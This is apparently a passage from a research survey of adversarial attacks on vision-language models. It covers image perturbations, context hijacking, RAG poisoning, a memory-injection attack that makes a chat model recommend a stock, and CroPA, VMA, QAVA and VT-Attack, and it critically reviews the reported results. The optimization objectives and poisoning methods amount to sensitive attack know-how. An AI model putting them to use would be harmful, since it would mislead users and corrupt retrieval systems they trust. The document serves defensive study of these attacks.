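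| Four-shot setting | COCO | Flickr30k | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.56 | 64.63 | 32.92 | 23.61 |
| Query image only, 1/255 | 11.30 | 8.51 | 1.86 | 4.68 |
| All images, 1/255 | 11.09 | 7.45 | 1.86 | 2.74 |
| Query image only, 4/255 | 2.14 | 1.52 | 1.12 | 2.58 |
| All images, 4/255 | 1.87 | 1.37 | 1.22 | 2.09 |

On COCO at 1/255, changing the query image alone lowered the score by more than 83 points, and changing the demonstrations too lowered it by another 0.21. Among the question-answering datasets, changing the demonstrations helped the attack most on VizWiz, by about two points. On OK-VQA at 4/255, the attack on all images did very slightly worse than the attack on the query image alone. The best possible attack on all images cannot be weaker, because the attacker could leave the demonstrations unchanged, so this difference must come from an imperfect search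 or from chance.

Targeted and untargeted attacks probably differ because an untargeted attacker will accept any wrong caption, which a small change to the query image is enough to produce, while a targeted attacker needs one exact sentence. Attacking the demonstrations as well matters most when that sentence is hard to produce within the available budget.

### An irrelevant picture and its caption

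An attacker who can choose what goes into the context may not need to alter any pixels. Jeong (2023), in *Hijacking Context in Large Multi-modal Models*, tested this using picture stories from the VIST dataset and FROMAGe, a model that connects an image encoder to a language model through linear layers. FROMAGe received a sequence of pictures with captions and had to caption a final picture.

In one example, the story was about an emergency, and FROMAGe's caption for the last picture fitted the story. After Jeong added a single picture and caption about a football game, FROMAGe described a football game instead, although most of its context was still about the emergency.

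The position of the added pair also affected the caption. In a story about a family, FROMAGe's caption remained mostly about the family when the football pair came early. As Jeong moved the pair closer to the query image, the caption became more about football.

GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, did not make this mistake. When Jeong placed the football pair between the fourth and fifth items of the family story, GPT-4V still wrote a caption about an aunt supervising children on an indoor swing set. Replacing the football pair with a rewritten caption and a generated picture did not reliably fix FROMAGe's answers.

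The evidence is a few published examples. Jeong gives no success rates, because a person would have had to check every caption against the picture and the story, and the comparison with GPT-4V rests on one test. The examples show that a misplaced pair can take over a caption, but not how often this happens or whether other pairs would also fail to mislead GPT-4V. None of the pairs were optimized, so the examples are little guide to how a model would respond to a pair that an attacker had designed to mislead it.

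### Spreading the effect from two images to the rest

Schlarmann and Hein's attacker computes the perturbed demonstrations together with one particular query image. Someone who posts pictures online cannot do this, because they don't know which other images the model will receive, how many there will be, or in what order. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI, describes an attack designed for this situation. In one of its scenarios, a model processes a web page on which the attacker controls only an advertisement.

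LAMP is an untargeted attack that learns universal perturbations, fixed patterns of pixel changes that can be added to any image. The researchers trained the patterns on Mantis-CLIP, an open model for prompts with several images, using 17,000 examples and a perturbation budget of 12/255. They then applied the same patterns to other models without further training.

The training objective combines five losses. One makes the correct tokens less probable. Two others push the model's hidden states and attention patterns away from those it has on clean images. A fourth, the "contagious" loss, is meant to make the perturbed images affect the clean ones:

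$$L_{\text{contagious}} = -\,\underset{l,\,h}{\mathrm{mean}} \; \sum_{i \in C,\; j \in N} a^{l,h}_{ij}$$

Here $C$ is the set of clean positions, including text, and $N$ is the set of positions that hold perturbed images. The attention weight $a^{l,h}_{ij}$ measures how much position $i$ draws on position $j$ in layer $l$ and attention head $h$, and the loss averages over all layers and heads. Because of the minus sign, lowering the loss raises these weights. The hidden states at the clean positions then contain more information from the perturbed images, even though the clean images' pixels are unchanged.

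The fifth loss deals with image order. Prompts with several images often label them "image 1", "image 2" and so on, and a perturbation might work only under one label. This loss therefore reduces attention from image positions to their labels.

Ishmam and colleagues found that success rose markedly when they perturbed two images instead of one, but hardly at all when they perturbed more. Success was highest when they perturbed the first two images, slightly lower with the last two, and lowest with only the first or only the last. This differs from Jeong's examples, in which the irrelevant pair had more influence when it was near the query. One possible reason is that each token in a language model attends to earlier tokens, so an early image can affect everything that follows it.

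With two perturbations, the average success rates over five multi-image benchmarks were as follows:

| Model under attack | Best earlier attack | LAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Mantis-CLIP (used for training) | 51.5% | 71.9% |
| Mantis-SIGLIP | 51.6% | 71.9% |
| Mantis-Idefics2 | 49.2% | 72.4% |
| VILA-1.5 | 56.1% | 76.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 58.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 64.4% | 79.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 62.5% | 79.4% |

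The average was lowest on NLVR2 (59.7%), which tests whether a model can tell if a statement is true of a pair of photographs, and highest on BLINK (85.7%), a test of visual perception. It was 76.0% on Q-Bench, 77.7% on Mantis-Eval and 80.0% on MVBench.

Oddly, the attack did no better on the model used for training than on any of the others. This may be partly because any incorrect answer counts as a success, even on questions the model would have got wrong without the attack. An extended version of *LAMP* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Under the weakest earlier attack, Mantis-CLIP was wrong on 19.33% of NLVR2 questions and 56.44% of BLINK questions. Its error rates on clean images were probably no higher, since an attack would not normally improve its answers. Under LAMP, the rates were 52.73% and 84.46%, so the attack clearly did damage on both benchmarks, but ordinary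 mistakes could account for much of the BLINK figure.

The comparison with earlier attacks also needs caution. One of them, Jailbreak-MLLM, has the same five success rates on VILA-1.5 as on LLaVA-v1.6, to two decimal places. This is very unlikely to be chance, and at least one set of figures is probably a copying error.

It is less clear how much of the damage comes from contagion. Adding the contagious loss to the first three losses raised success on Mantis-Eval by 3.2 to 5.4 points, depending on the model. Removing it from the complete attack on Mantis-CLIP lowered the rate from 73.43% to 70.32% in the main ablation, but an appendix gives 61.1% for what appears to be the same test. Most of these measurements suggest that contagion contributes modestly. LAMP succeeded against Mantis-CLIP in 73.45% of cases on MM-Vet, about as often as on Mantis-Eval. Each MM-Vet question has only one image,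 so the attack can evidently work without spreading between images. NLVR2 is also a poor test of spreading, because two perturbations would cover both photographs in each example.

The extended version adds results for captioning on COCO and question answering on OK-VQA. LAMP scored 72.6% and 73.4% on Mantis-CLIP, compared with 23.2% and 29.5% for X-Transfer, an earlier universal attack. It scored 73.1% and 74.5% on LLaVA, and 78.3% and 80.7% on MiniGPT-4. It is unclear whether these percentages are success rates based on CIDEr and VQA accuracy or measures of similarity between the model's output and the word "Unknown", because descriptions of them differ. LAMP appears to disrupt both tasks more than X-Transfer does, but these percentages are not comparable with the caption scores from OpenFlamingo.

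### Who can supply the context

Outsiders normally can't tamper with a fixed set of demonstrations written by a developer, but they have a better chance when software collects the context automatically. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection for material related to the user's question and adds what it finds to the prompt. In multimodal RAG, this material is often a captioned image, which has the same form as a demonstration but serves as evidence about the world instead of an example of the task.

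Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MM-PoisonRAG*, studied an attacker who can add image-text pairs to such a collection but cannot edit the existing ones. For each question, the attacker picks a false answer, then has GPT-4 write a caption that supports it and Stable Diffusion generate a matching picture. If the question is what colour dress a singer wore to a gala and the answer is black, the attacker adds a picture of her in white. The attacker does not need access to the models under attack.

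A stronger attacker knows the weights of the retriever, the component that searches the collection. This attacker also changes the picture's pixels to raise its similarity to the question:

$$\max_{I} \; \cos\big(f_I(I), f_T(Q)\big)$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the retriever's image and text encoders, $I$ is the picture, and $Q$ is the question. The projected updates keep the picture close to the generated original. The pixel changes serve only to get the picture into the context, and the false content does the rest.

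Ha and colleagues used two question-answering datasets, MultimodalQA and WebQA, and kept only questions that two models had answered wrongly without retrieval. The following results are for LLaVA when it received the retriever's top results directly, one pair per question on MultimodalQA and two on WebQA:

| Dataset and attacker | False pair retrieved | Attacker's answer given | Correct answers, before and after |
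|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA, no access | 36.0% | 22.4% | 59.2% → 41.6% |
| MultimodalQA, retriever access | 88.8% | 56.8% | 59.2% → 11.2% |
| WebQA, no access | 58.1% | 19.4% | 26.0% → 21.2% |
| WebQA, retriever access | 99.8% | 23.0% | 26.0% → 16.0% |

Some systems add a reranker, a model that checks whether each retrieved pair is relevant. Adding one made the attack that doesn't need model access more effective, since a false caption written to answer the question still looks relevant. With Qwen-VL-Chat as both reranker and answering model, the attacker's answer appeared in 46.4% of MultimodalQA cases when the reranker also used captions, compared with 26.4% without reranking.

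Ha and colleagues attribute the weaker results on WebQA to the second retrieved pair, which may be a true one that lets the model recover. This can explain only part of the difference, because when the attacker had access to the retriever, the system found just 10.9% of the true pairs, or about one for every five questions. LLaVA also answered only 26.0% of the WebQA questions correctly before the attack. On both datasets, it gave the attacker's answer about as often as it had originally answered correctly, so it may have used the false pairs about as well as the true ones.

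The same researchers tried to disrupt every question with a single image. They started from random noise and optimized it to resemble all the questions, to rank as relevant in the reranker, and to make the answering model reply "sorry". With full access to the retriever, reranker and answering model, one such image reduced WebQA accuracy to between 0% and 0.6%, depending on the models and the reranking. Because the image starts as noise, a person would easily notice it in a collection of photographs.

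More recent attacks alter only the image or only its text. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts false information in the image and leaves captions and other text unchanged. Without access to the models, the attack succeeded in 40.16% to 65.40% of cases against collections of 30,000 entries. It also had an average success rate above 60% on models that could answer the questions correctly from their own knowledge. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) changes only the text attached to an image and reached success rates of up to 91%. An attacker who can edit only the image or only the text may therefore be able to mislead the model.

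These experiments show that outsiders could supply false context through a shared collection. They do not test demonstrations, and most of the false pictures are newly made images rather than photographs with small pixel changes. Schlarmann and Hein's gain of 32.8 points therefore applies to an attacker who controls the developer's examples, and does not measure the risk from a poisoned search collection.

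An ordinary user can also supply the context without knowing it. An image usually stays in a chat model's context after the first question, so a picture that someone downloaded and asked about can affect a later answer on another subject. Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, built images that change the model's answer only when a chosen topic comes up. In one test, the user asks where a landmark is, talks about other things, and finally asks which stock to buy, and the model recommends GameStop.

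Their objective adds the log-probabilities of two answers:

$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \log p(y_a \mid t_a, \tilde{x}) + \log p(y_b \mid c^{(k)}, t_b, \tilde{x})$$

The first term preserves the correct answer $y_a$ to an ordinary opening question $t_a$. The second makes the attacker's message $y_b$ likely when the user asks the trigger question $t_b$ after a conversation $c^{(k)}$. During optimization, the attack varies the length of that conversation, up to eight turns.

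With a budget of 8/255 and 2,000 steps, the attack succeeded on all three models, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. An image counted as successful only if the model gave the target message at the right time and not before. On Qwen3-VL, an attack that used a single prompt and target, as in 2023, failed almost completely after the first turn. Adding a fixed eight-turn conversation to the optimization helped considerably, and varying the conversation's length worked best. The attacker never controls the user's conversation here, but the attack works better when the image is optimized for the kind of context in which it will appear.

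## Attacking only the answer or only the image encoder

An attacker may not need to work on the context. Luo and colleagues kept the ordinary loss on the answer and made the adversarial image work under new prompts by training it against harder ones. Other researchers compute the attack without the language model and damage the image features that every later answer depends on.

### Training the image against hostile prompts

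Luo and colleagues compared three output-only attacks. Single-P optimizes the image under one prompt. Multi-P adds up the loss over several fixed prompts, ten by default. CroPA also uses ten prompts but keeps changing them during the optimization to make the target answer less likely. If $\delta$ is the image perturbation and $\eta$ is the change to the prompt, CroPA solves

$$\min_{\delta} \max_{\eta} \; L\big(f(x+\delta,\, p+\eta),\, \hat{y}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

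A language model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, its embedding. CroPA adds the change $\eta$, a set of small numbers, to these vectors and leaves the prompt's wording unchanged. Embeddings are continuous, like pixel values, so the attacker can use gradients to change them too. At each step, the attacker picks one of the ten prompts at random, including any earlier changes to its embeddings, and updates the pixels by projected gradient descent. At regular intervals, the attacker also moves that prompt's embeddings in the direction that raises the loss.

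At the end, the attacker discards the prompt changes, so the model receives the user's original prompt and only the image is altered.

The hostile changes help because fixed prompts soon stop providing useful feedback. If the target answer has a probability of 90% under all ten prompts, the loss is about 0.1 for each, and further steps can reduce it very little. If a change to one prompt lowers the probability to 20%, the loss under that prompt rises to 1.6, exposing a weakness that further steps can correct. An extra written prompt may not expose any weakness, since it may resemble prompts on which the image already works.

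Luo and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they varied how strongly the prompt updates counteracted the attack. In a version of CroPA that updates the image and prompt equally often, a prompt step size of 0.001 produced the highest success rate, although smaller steps reached a lower final loss. With a step size of 0.01, the prompts changed too quickly for the optimization to converge.

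They also argued that altered prompts reach parts of the embedding space that written prompts cannot. When they converted each altered embedding back to the nearest token, they recovered the original words, so no different wording would have produced the same embeddings. In a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, the altered versions of one set of prompts covered a larger area than that set and a second written set combined. But t-SNE does not preserve areas reliably, so the success rates are better evidence.

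### What extra prompts can and cannot achieve

The main test used OpenFlamingo-9B, COCO photographs and a budget of 16/255, with "unknown" as the target. The zero-shot success rates were as follows:

| Attack | General questions | Questions written for the image | Classification | Captioning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-P | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Multi-P | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
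| CroPA | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Using ten prompts instead of one produced most of the improvement, raising the overall rate by 0.40. The hostile changes added another 0.12, helping most on general questions and hardly at all on captioning, where CroPA still failed about two-thirds of the time.

"Unknown" is a natural answer to a question but an odd caption, which may partly explain the difference. The model also matters, since CroPA reached 0.84 for captioning on BLIP-2 with the same target. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, question answering was instead the hardest task. A low success rate on one task may therefore reflect the choice of target and model more than the task itself.

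Adding prompts soon stopped helping Multi-P. The overall success rates for "unknown" were:

| Prompts used | Multi-P, OpenFlamingo | CroPA, OpenFlamingo | Multi-P, BLIP-2 | CroPA, BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

With one prompt, Multi-P is the same attack as Single-P. Beyond ten prompts, Multi-P stopped improving on both models, while CroPA still improved slightly. CroPA with five prompts did better than Multi-P with a hundred, so CroPA's advantage cannot come from the number of prompts alone.

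CroPA's advantage over Multi-P was smaller with a tighter budget. At 8/255 on OpenFlamingo, its overall success rate was 0.45, against 0.39 for Multi-P, and both attacks almost always failed at captioning. Doubling the budget from 16/255 to 32/255 raised CroPA's rate only from 0.74 to 0.75. Some target texts were also harder to elicit, even with hostile prompts. CroPA's rate was 0.87 for "metaphor" but 0.55 for "not sure", and for "I do not know" it was 0.49, only slightly above Multi-P's 0.47.

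### The 2025 reproduction and its improvements

*Revisiting CroPA* repeated the main experiment with the original code and obtained similar overall success rates for "unknown": 0.29 for Single-P, 0.61 for Multi-P and 0.77 for CroPA. It confirmed that CroPA keeps its advantage as the number of prompts grows. Overall success also rose with more optimization steps, but success on individual tasks fluctuated.

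Captioning results were less stable across the two studies. For "not sure", CroPA's captioning rate was 0.17 in the original experiment and 0.001 in the reproduction. In the reproduction, CroPA was especially weak at classification and captioning when the target was an abstract phrase such as "not sure" or "too late". This is hard to reconcile with the reproduction's conclusion that the target's meaning does not matter, though "metaphor" is also abstract and reached 0.87.

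CroPA is also slow and memory-intensive. In the reproduction, attacking 50 images took more than six hours and needed almost all of a graphics processor's 48 GB of memory.

The first of three proposed improvements replaces CroPA's starting point. Stable Diffusion XL makes a picture $\hat{x}$ from the target text. The attacker then looks for a starting perturbation that brings the original image's encoder features close to those of this picture:

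$$\delta_{\text{init}} = \underset{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min} \; \| E(x+\delta) - E(\hat{x}) \|_2^2$$

where $E$ is the image encoder. This takes 20 to 25 seconds per image, after which CroPA runs as usual. On BLIP-2, the reported success rate rose from 0.84 to 0.93 for "bomb" and from 0.85 to 0.93 for "too late".

The reported gain for "unknown", from 0.77 to 0.90, is less reliable. The BLIP-2 baseline figures for this target and for "I am sorry" are identical to the corresponding OpenFlamingo figures on every task, to four decimal places, so they were probably copied from the wrong model. Luo and colleagues measured 0.86 for CroPA on BLIP-2, and against that baseline the gain for "unknown" would be about 0.04.

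The second improvement adds a loss inside the image encoder. The encoder divides an image into patches, and its attention layers pass information between patches using value vectors. The added loss is meant to make the altered image's value vectors resemble those of a picture of the target. For "bomb" on BLIP-2, this raised the overall success rate from 0.84 to 0.97 and the captioning success rate from 0.70 to 0.98.

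With "bomb" as the target on OpenFlamingo, *Revisiting CroPA* reports an increase from 0.82 to 0.93. Here too the baselines are doubtful, because three of CroPA's four task figures match those for Multi-P on BLIP-2 with a different target. Attacking the encoder as well as the answer probably helps, but how much is uncertain. An attack with either improvement also no longer targets only the output.

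The third improvement applies when one perturbation is used for many images. During training, the attacker mixes in parts of other images so that the perturbation depends less on any one image. On new images, CroPA misled the model in 44% of untargeted trials without mixing, 56% with rectangular pieces pasted in, and 71% with images blended together. The reproduction also compared CroPA with the Contextual-Injection Attack and found the opposite ranking to the one Yang and colleagues reported.

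### A prompt perturbation that helps the image

A learnable prompt perturbation can also work with the image instead of against it. Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, describe an attack called MMAS that makes both perturbations lower the loss on the target answer:

$$\min_{\delta,\,\eta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,p} \Big[ L\big(f(x+\delta,\, p+\eta),\, \hat{y}\big) + \lambda R(\delta, \eta) \Big]$$

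The attack learns one image perturbation and one prompt perturbation for all images and prompts. The image perturbation follows texture patterns, and the term $R$ is meant to align the effects of the two perturbations.

The difference from CroPA matters when the user types an ordinary prompt. CroPA optimizes its image to work despite hostile changes to the prompt, so the attack should be easier without them. An MMAS image is optimized to rely on helpful changes, so it may lose part of its effect when they are absent. The paper is unclear about whether it tests the image with or without these changes, because it describes the prompt perturbation both as present only during training and as part of the final attack.

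Fang and colleagues present MMAS as a black-box attack in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs, not their probabilities. But their procedure estimates gradients from the target text's log-probability, which such an attacker would not have. It also adds numbers to prompt embeddings, which an attacker who can only send text to the model cannot do.

The MMAS results are weak evidence that helpful prompt perturbations improve an attack. On COCO, MMAS had overall success rates between about 0.85 and 0.90 on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2, but clean inputs already scored between 0.36 and 0.46. On three of the four models, MMAS beat one baseline by exactly 0.050 on every task and another by exactly 0.080. Separate measurements would not normally differ by the same amount each time.

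### Controlling every word of the answer

There is much better evidence that an output-only attack can control a long answer when the attacker knows the prompt. *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, introduced an attack called VMA. It uses a new search method to pursue the usual targeted objective, which is to maximise the probability of a complete sequence of output tokens.

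Ordinary projected gradient descent failed to produce working images when they tried it on LLaVA with random pairs of prompts and images. They suggest that errors build up because each output token depends on the previous ones, and that clipping disrupts the gradients. VMA avoids clipping by writing the image as

$$x' = x_{\text{low}} + \sigma(z)\,(x_{\text{high}} - x_{\text{low}})$$

Here $x_{\text{low}}$ and $x_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest pixel values that the budget allows, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The attacker can change $z$ freely while the image stays within the budget. VMA also uses Adam, an optimizer that computes each step from the current and earlier gradients.

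The main test combined five prompts, ten images and ten target texts, for 500 trials per model. In one example, the user asks for a description of the image and the model replies with the full name of the NeurIPS conference. GPT-4o checked whether each output met the attack's criterion. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time on average across LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL, and the lowest rate for any combination of model and prompt was 78%. Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL have identical figures for four of the five prompts, which may be a copying error.

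VMA also worked on questions about a particular object. Xiaosen Wang and colleagues showed the models 518 images and asked whether each contained a certain object, which it always did. The models wrongly answered no in fewer than 7% of cases on clean images, and in at least 98.97% on images attacked with a budget of 4/255. An attacker who knows the question therefore has little need to change the predictions at the image and prompt positions.

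The attack could also make a model do a different task from the one the user requested. On 1,000 COCO images, the researchers tried to make models give a caption instead of answering a question. With a perturbation size of 4/255, this succeeded in 67% of cases on LLaVA and 87% on Phi-3. Because an ordinary answer can meet the criterion for another task, the rates were 32% and 38% even without a perturbation, so the perturbation accounted for only part of the measured success.

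There is much less evidence that the attack works on unknown prompts. One altered image made LLaVA answer "Joe Biden" both when asked who won the 2024 US presidential election and when asked who was president in 2025. The same image produced repeated wrong answers on two other subjects, each with two closely related questions. These examples do not test whether the image can also control the answer to an unrelated question. Wang and colleagues report that VMA transfers poorly to models with different architectures and becomes less effective as the target text gets longer.

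### Leaving out the language model

The language model is usually the largest part of a vision-language model, so computing gradients through it takes a lot of memory and time. An attacker can avoid this cost by stopping the computation earlier. The QAVA attack by Zhang and colleagues stops at the Q-Former's output. It is neither an output-only nor an encoder-only attack, because it needs the Q-Former but makes no use of the answer. Zhang and colleagues compared its cost with that of the usual answer loss on InstructBLIP:

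| Attack | Time | Memory | VQA score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.00 |
| Answer loss, one test question | 208 s | 32.62 GB | 57.07 |
| Answer loss, all 50 test questions | 7,788 s | 32.62 GB | 42.41 |
| Q-Former loss, ten random questions | 387 s | 6.30 GB | 44.85 |

QAVA used 5% of the time and about a fifth of the memory that the attack on all 50 test questions needed. An attacker could run it on a consumer graphics card.

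The result also held on VizWiz, a dataset of photographs taken by blind people, with one question each. InstructBLIP scored 33.08 on the clean images, 10.48 after an attack on the exact question, and 10.69 after QAVA with ten unrelated questions. QAVA's advantage was less consistent on other models. On all four versions of InstructBLIP, QAVA with ten random questions did more damage than the answer loss with 25 questions, but this was true on only two of the four versions of BLIP-2.

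Questions about the image's content were hardly better than random ones. When MiniGPT-4 generated ten questions for each image, InstructBLIP's score after the attack was 43.26, compared with 44.85 for random questions. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot explain why unrelated questions work so well.

### Damaging the encoder's output in three ways

An encoder-only attack never processes the prompt, so it cannot adapt too closely to one wording. In *Break the Visual Perception*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) designed VT-Attack, an untargeted attack of this kind that works on the vectors the encoder produces for image patches.

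VT-Attack maximises three losses:

$$L_{\text{feature}} = \sum_i d(v'_i, v_i)$$

$$L_{\text{relation}} = \sum_i d(v'_i, c_i)$$

$$L_{\text{semantics}} = \frac{1}{1 + \cos(g', t)}$$

The feature loss moves each patch's vector $v'_i$ away from its clean value $v_i$. The distance $d$ can be the mean squared error or another measure of difference.

The attack includes a relation loss because a vector can move while staying close to the vectors of related patches. For example, the patches that show a dog in a photograph tend to have similar vectors. The attacker sorts the clean vectors into clusters and computes the centre of each. The loss then moves each altered vector away from $c_i$, the centre of its original cluster. This is meant to make it harder for the language model to tell which parts of the picture belong together.

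The semantics loss compares the whole image with its correct caption. CLIP image encoders produce an extra vector $g'$ that summarises the image, and a matching text encoder turns the caption into a vector $t$. The loss rises as $g'$ and $t$ become less similar. VT-Attack therefore needs a caption and CLIP's text encoder as well as the image encoder, though the caption and text encoder are easy to obtain when the image encoder is public.

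Yubo Wang and colleagues tested the attack on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, LLaMA-Adapter-v2, InstructBLIP, Otter, OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and mPLUG-Owl-2. They report that the combined attack did more damage than earlier methods and than any of its three losses alone. They also found that the same altered image could cause wrong answers to different questions and worked on different models with the same image encoder. An attacker can therefore prepare one image against a public encoder and use it on several models that share that encoder.

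### When images work on other models

Transfer between models depends heavily on the attacker's goal. When Luo and colleagues tested CroPA images made with BLIP-2 on InstructBLIP, the model gave the exact target in 8% of cases, and the rate in the other direction was 6%. The rate was close to zero between models with very different architectures.

QAVA's untargeted images transferred far better between the same two families. Zhang and colleagues built images on BLIP-2 with the OPT-2.7B language model, and these lowered InstructBLIP's score from 78.00 to 44.93. Images built on InstructBLIP itself lowered it to 44.85, so using the other model barely weakened the attack. The two models have similar image encoders and Q-Formers, and the attack doesn't use their language models, which differ.

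Part of this contrast comes from the scoring, because QAVA counted any wrong answer as a success. *Revisiting CroPA* repeated the transfer test with an untargeted criterion, and CroPA images made on BLIP-2 succeeded on InstructBLIP 51% of the time. The added loss on value vectors raised this to 69%. It also raised the rate from 30% to 53% on LLaVA and from 14% to 23% on OpenFlamingo. Output-only attacks can therefore transfer, and also attacking the encoder makes them transfer better.

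Transfer was weaker when the encoders differed. The best QAVA images from InstructBLIP lowered LLaVA-1.5's VQA score only from 78.32 to 63.86, even with two standard techniques for improving transfer. Captioning followed the same pattern, although the attack had used only questions:

| Model writing the captions | CIDEr, clean images | CIDEr, QAVA images from InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 160.5 | 16.9 |
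| MiniGPT-4 | 89.7 | 12.9 to 18.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 116.9 | 79.9 to 86.5 |

The ranges cover images that Zhang and colleagues built on four versions of InstructBLIP. MiniGPT-4 uses the same type of image encoder as InstructBLIP, and its captions became almost useless. LLaVA uses a different encoder and kept most of its captioning ability. Damage to the Q-Former's output also carried over better from questions to captions on InstructBLIP itself, where images built with the ordinary answer loss lowered the captioning score only to 71.4.

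Closed models are a harder test because an attacker may not know which image encoder they use. Attack-Bard, a 2023 attack on Google's chatbot Bard that Zhang and colleagues cite, used surrogate models to create its images. It used a single captioning prompt, "Describe this image", so it did not test transfer across prompts. The results for CroPA, QAVA and the Contextual-Injection Attack come from open models, so they do not show how often such images would mislead a current commercial model.

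### Exact targets and surviving details

Encoder attacks give the attacker less control over the wording of an answer. The encoder's output describes an image, so an attacker who wants a particular answer usually needs a picture that represents it. Such a picture is easy to find for a dog but hard to find for "Please reset your password". A picture of a login page would more likely make the model describe the page than tell the user to reset a password. Even for ordinary captions, the attack by Xie and colleagues almost never produced the chosen text on LLaVA. Using gradients from the language model lets VMA control a whole sentence but makes the attack transfer poorly.

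Damage to the image features can also leave some details intact. After Zhang and colleagues ran QAVA with ten random questions, InstructBLIP still scored 43.25 on questions with numerical answers, down from 69.68. Its overall score was 44.85 under this attack and 50.67 under a less visible version. Some correct answers may be lucky guesses, but an attacker who needs the model to get one particular detail wrong cannot rely on general damage to the image.

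## When surrounding text protects the model and when it misleads it

An encoder-only attack damages the picture but not the prompt, so the model may still find the answer in the text. This may be why Cui and colleagues found that context protects models. But a false sentence can also make a model that relies on text misdescribe an unaltered photograph.

### One sentence about the right object

Cui and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 with the FlanT5 language model, and InstructBLIP. For each COCO photograph, their attack measured how well the image encoder's output matched a short text for every object class, such as "a photo of a sheep". It then changed the pixels to make the correct class a worse match.

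Each model then had to name the main object in the picture. In a second round, the researchers changed only the prompt, adding a one-sentence description of the correct object. LLaVA had written these descriptions in advance, one for each class. In one example from Cui and colleagues, LLaVA found no animal in an attacked photograph of two sheep, but answered "Sheep" when the prompt included a sentence about the horns and woolly coats of sheep.

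The following table gives the percentage of objects each model named correctly. The normal attack had a budget of 8/255 and the strong one had a budget of 51/255.

| Model and prompt | Clean image | Normal PGD | Strong APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, question only | 87.51 | 48.25 | 8.11 |
| LLaVA, with description | 93.74 | 73.62 | 37.65 |
| BLIP-2, question only | 86.47 | 28.64 | 2.37 |
| BLIP-2, with description | 97.67 | 87.54 | 98.43 |
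| InstructBLIP, question only | 89.89 | 21.09 | 2.18 |
| InstructBLIP, with description | 88.94 | 66.92 | 89.22 |

Under the normal attack, the description raised accuracy by about 25 points for LLaVA, 59 for BLIP-2 and 46 for InstructBLIP. However, the description can give away the answer. The published description begins with "Sheep", so a model could answer correctly by copying a word from the prompt. The description also raised BLIP-2's accuracy by 11 points on clean images, where there was no attack to counter.

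Under the strong attack, BLIP-2 with the description scored slightly higher than it did on clean images. Its image encoder, tested separately, recognized the correct object in only 0.01% of these altered pictures. Cui and colleagues suspect that BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP ignored the image and answered from the description. This would also explain why the normal attack did more harm when the description was present. A mildly altered picture may still resemble some other object and conflict with the text, while a badly damaged one may not resemble anything.

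LLaVA's accuracy, by contrast, fell to 37.65% under the strong attack even with the description. This is far below what it should have scored by copying from the prompt, so the damaged image must still have affected its answers. Cui and colleagues suggest that the Q-Former explains the difference, because it blends image and text and may let the text outweigh the picture. This could be true of InstructBLIP, whose Q-Former receives the prompt, but BLIP-2's Q-Former processes only the image.

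They also suggest an explanation more favourable to context, that the description may help a model recognize what remains of the object in the damaged picture. This is compatible with LLaVA's results, since LLaVA's accuracy with the description fell as the damage increased, but not with BLIP-2's.

Cui and colleagues do not report two tests that would have helped to separate these explanations. One would give the models the description without a picture, to measure how much they can score from text alone. The other would give them a description of the wrong object, to check whether they follow false text. The experiment shows that a true description can restore a correct answer, but not that it helps the model recognize the object despite the pixel changes. Providing that description also requires already knowing the right object, a problem Cui and colleagues try to avoid with query decomposition,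 which asks about each candidate object separately.

### Questions that need little from the picture

The models lost the least accuracy on ScienceQA, a collection of multiple-choice school science questions. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 71.59% on clean images to 68.77% under normal PGD and 64.75% under strong PGD. BLIP-2's fell from 74.71% to 69.71% and 63.06% under the same attacks. Cui and colleagues contrast an 8.10% drop for the full models with a 99.73% drop for their image encoders.

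We can learn little from this contrast about how well the models resist the attack because, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge, the text of a ScienceQA question is often enough to answer it. If LLaVA could score 65% without any pictures, its score under the strong attack would mean that the pictures no longer helped at all, even though the score fell by only about seven points. Without a text-only score, we cannot tell how close this is to the truth.

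The encoder's score is also a poor measure of how much visual information survives an attack. Besides PGD and APGD, Cui and colleagues used an attack called CW, which tries to keep the total pixel change small. Its strong version reduced the accuracy of LLaVA's image encoder on COCO objects to 0.04%, but LLaVA still named 77.1% of the objects correctly with no description in the prompt. An attack can therefore make the encoder fail its matching test while leaving the language model plenty of information.

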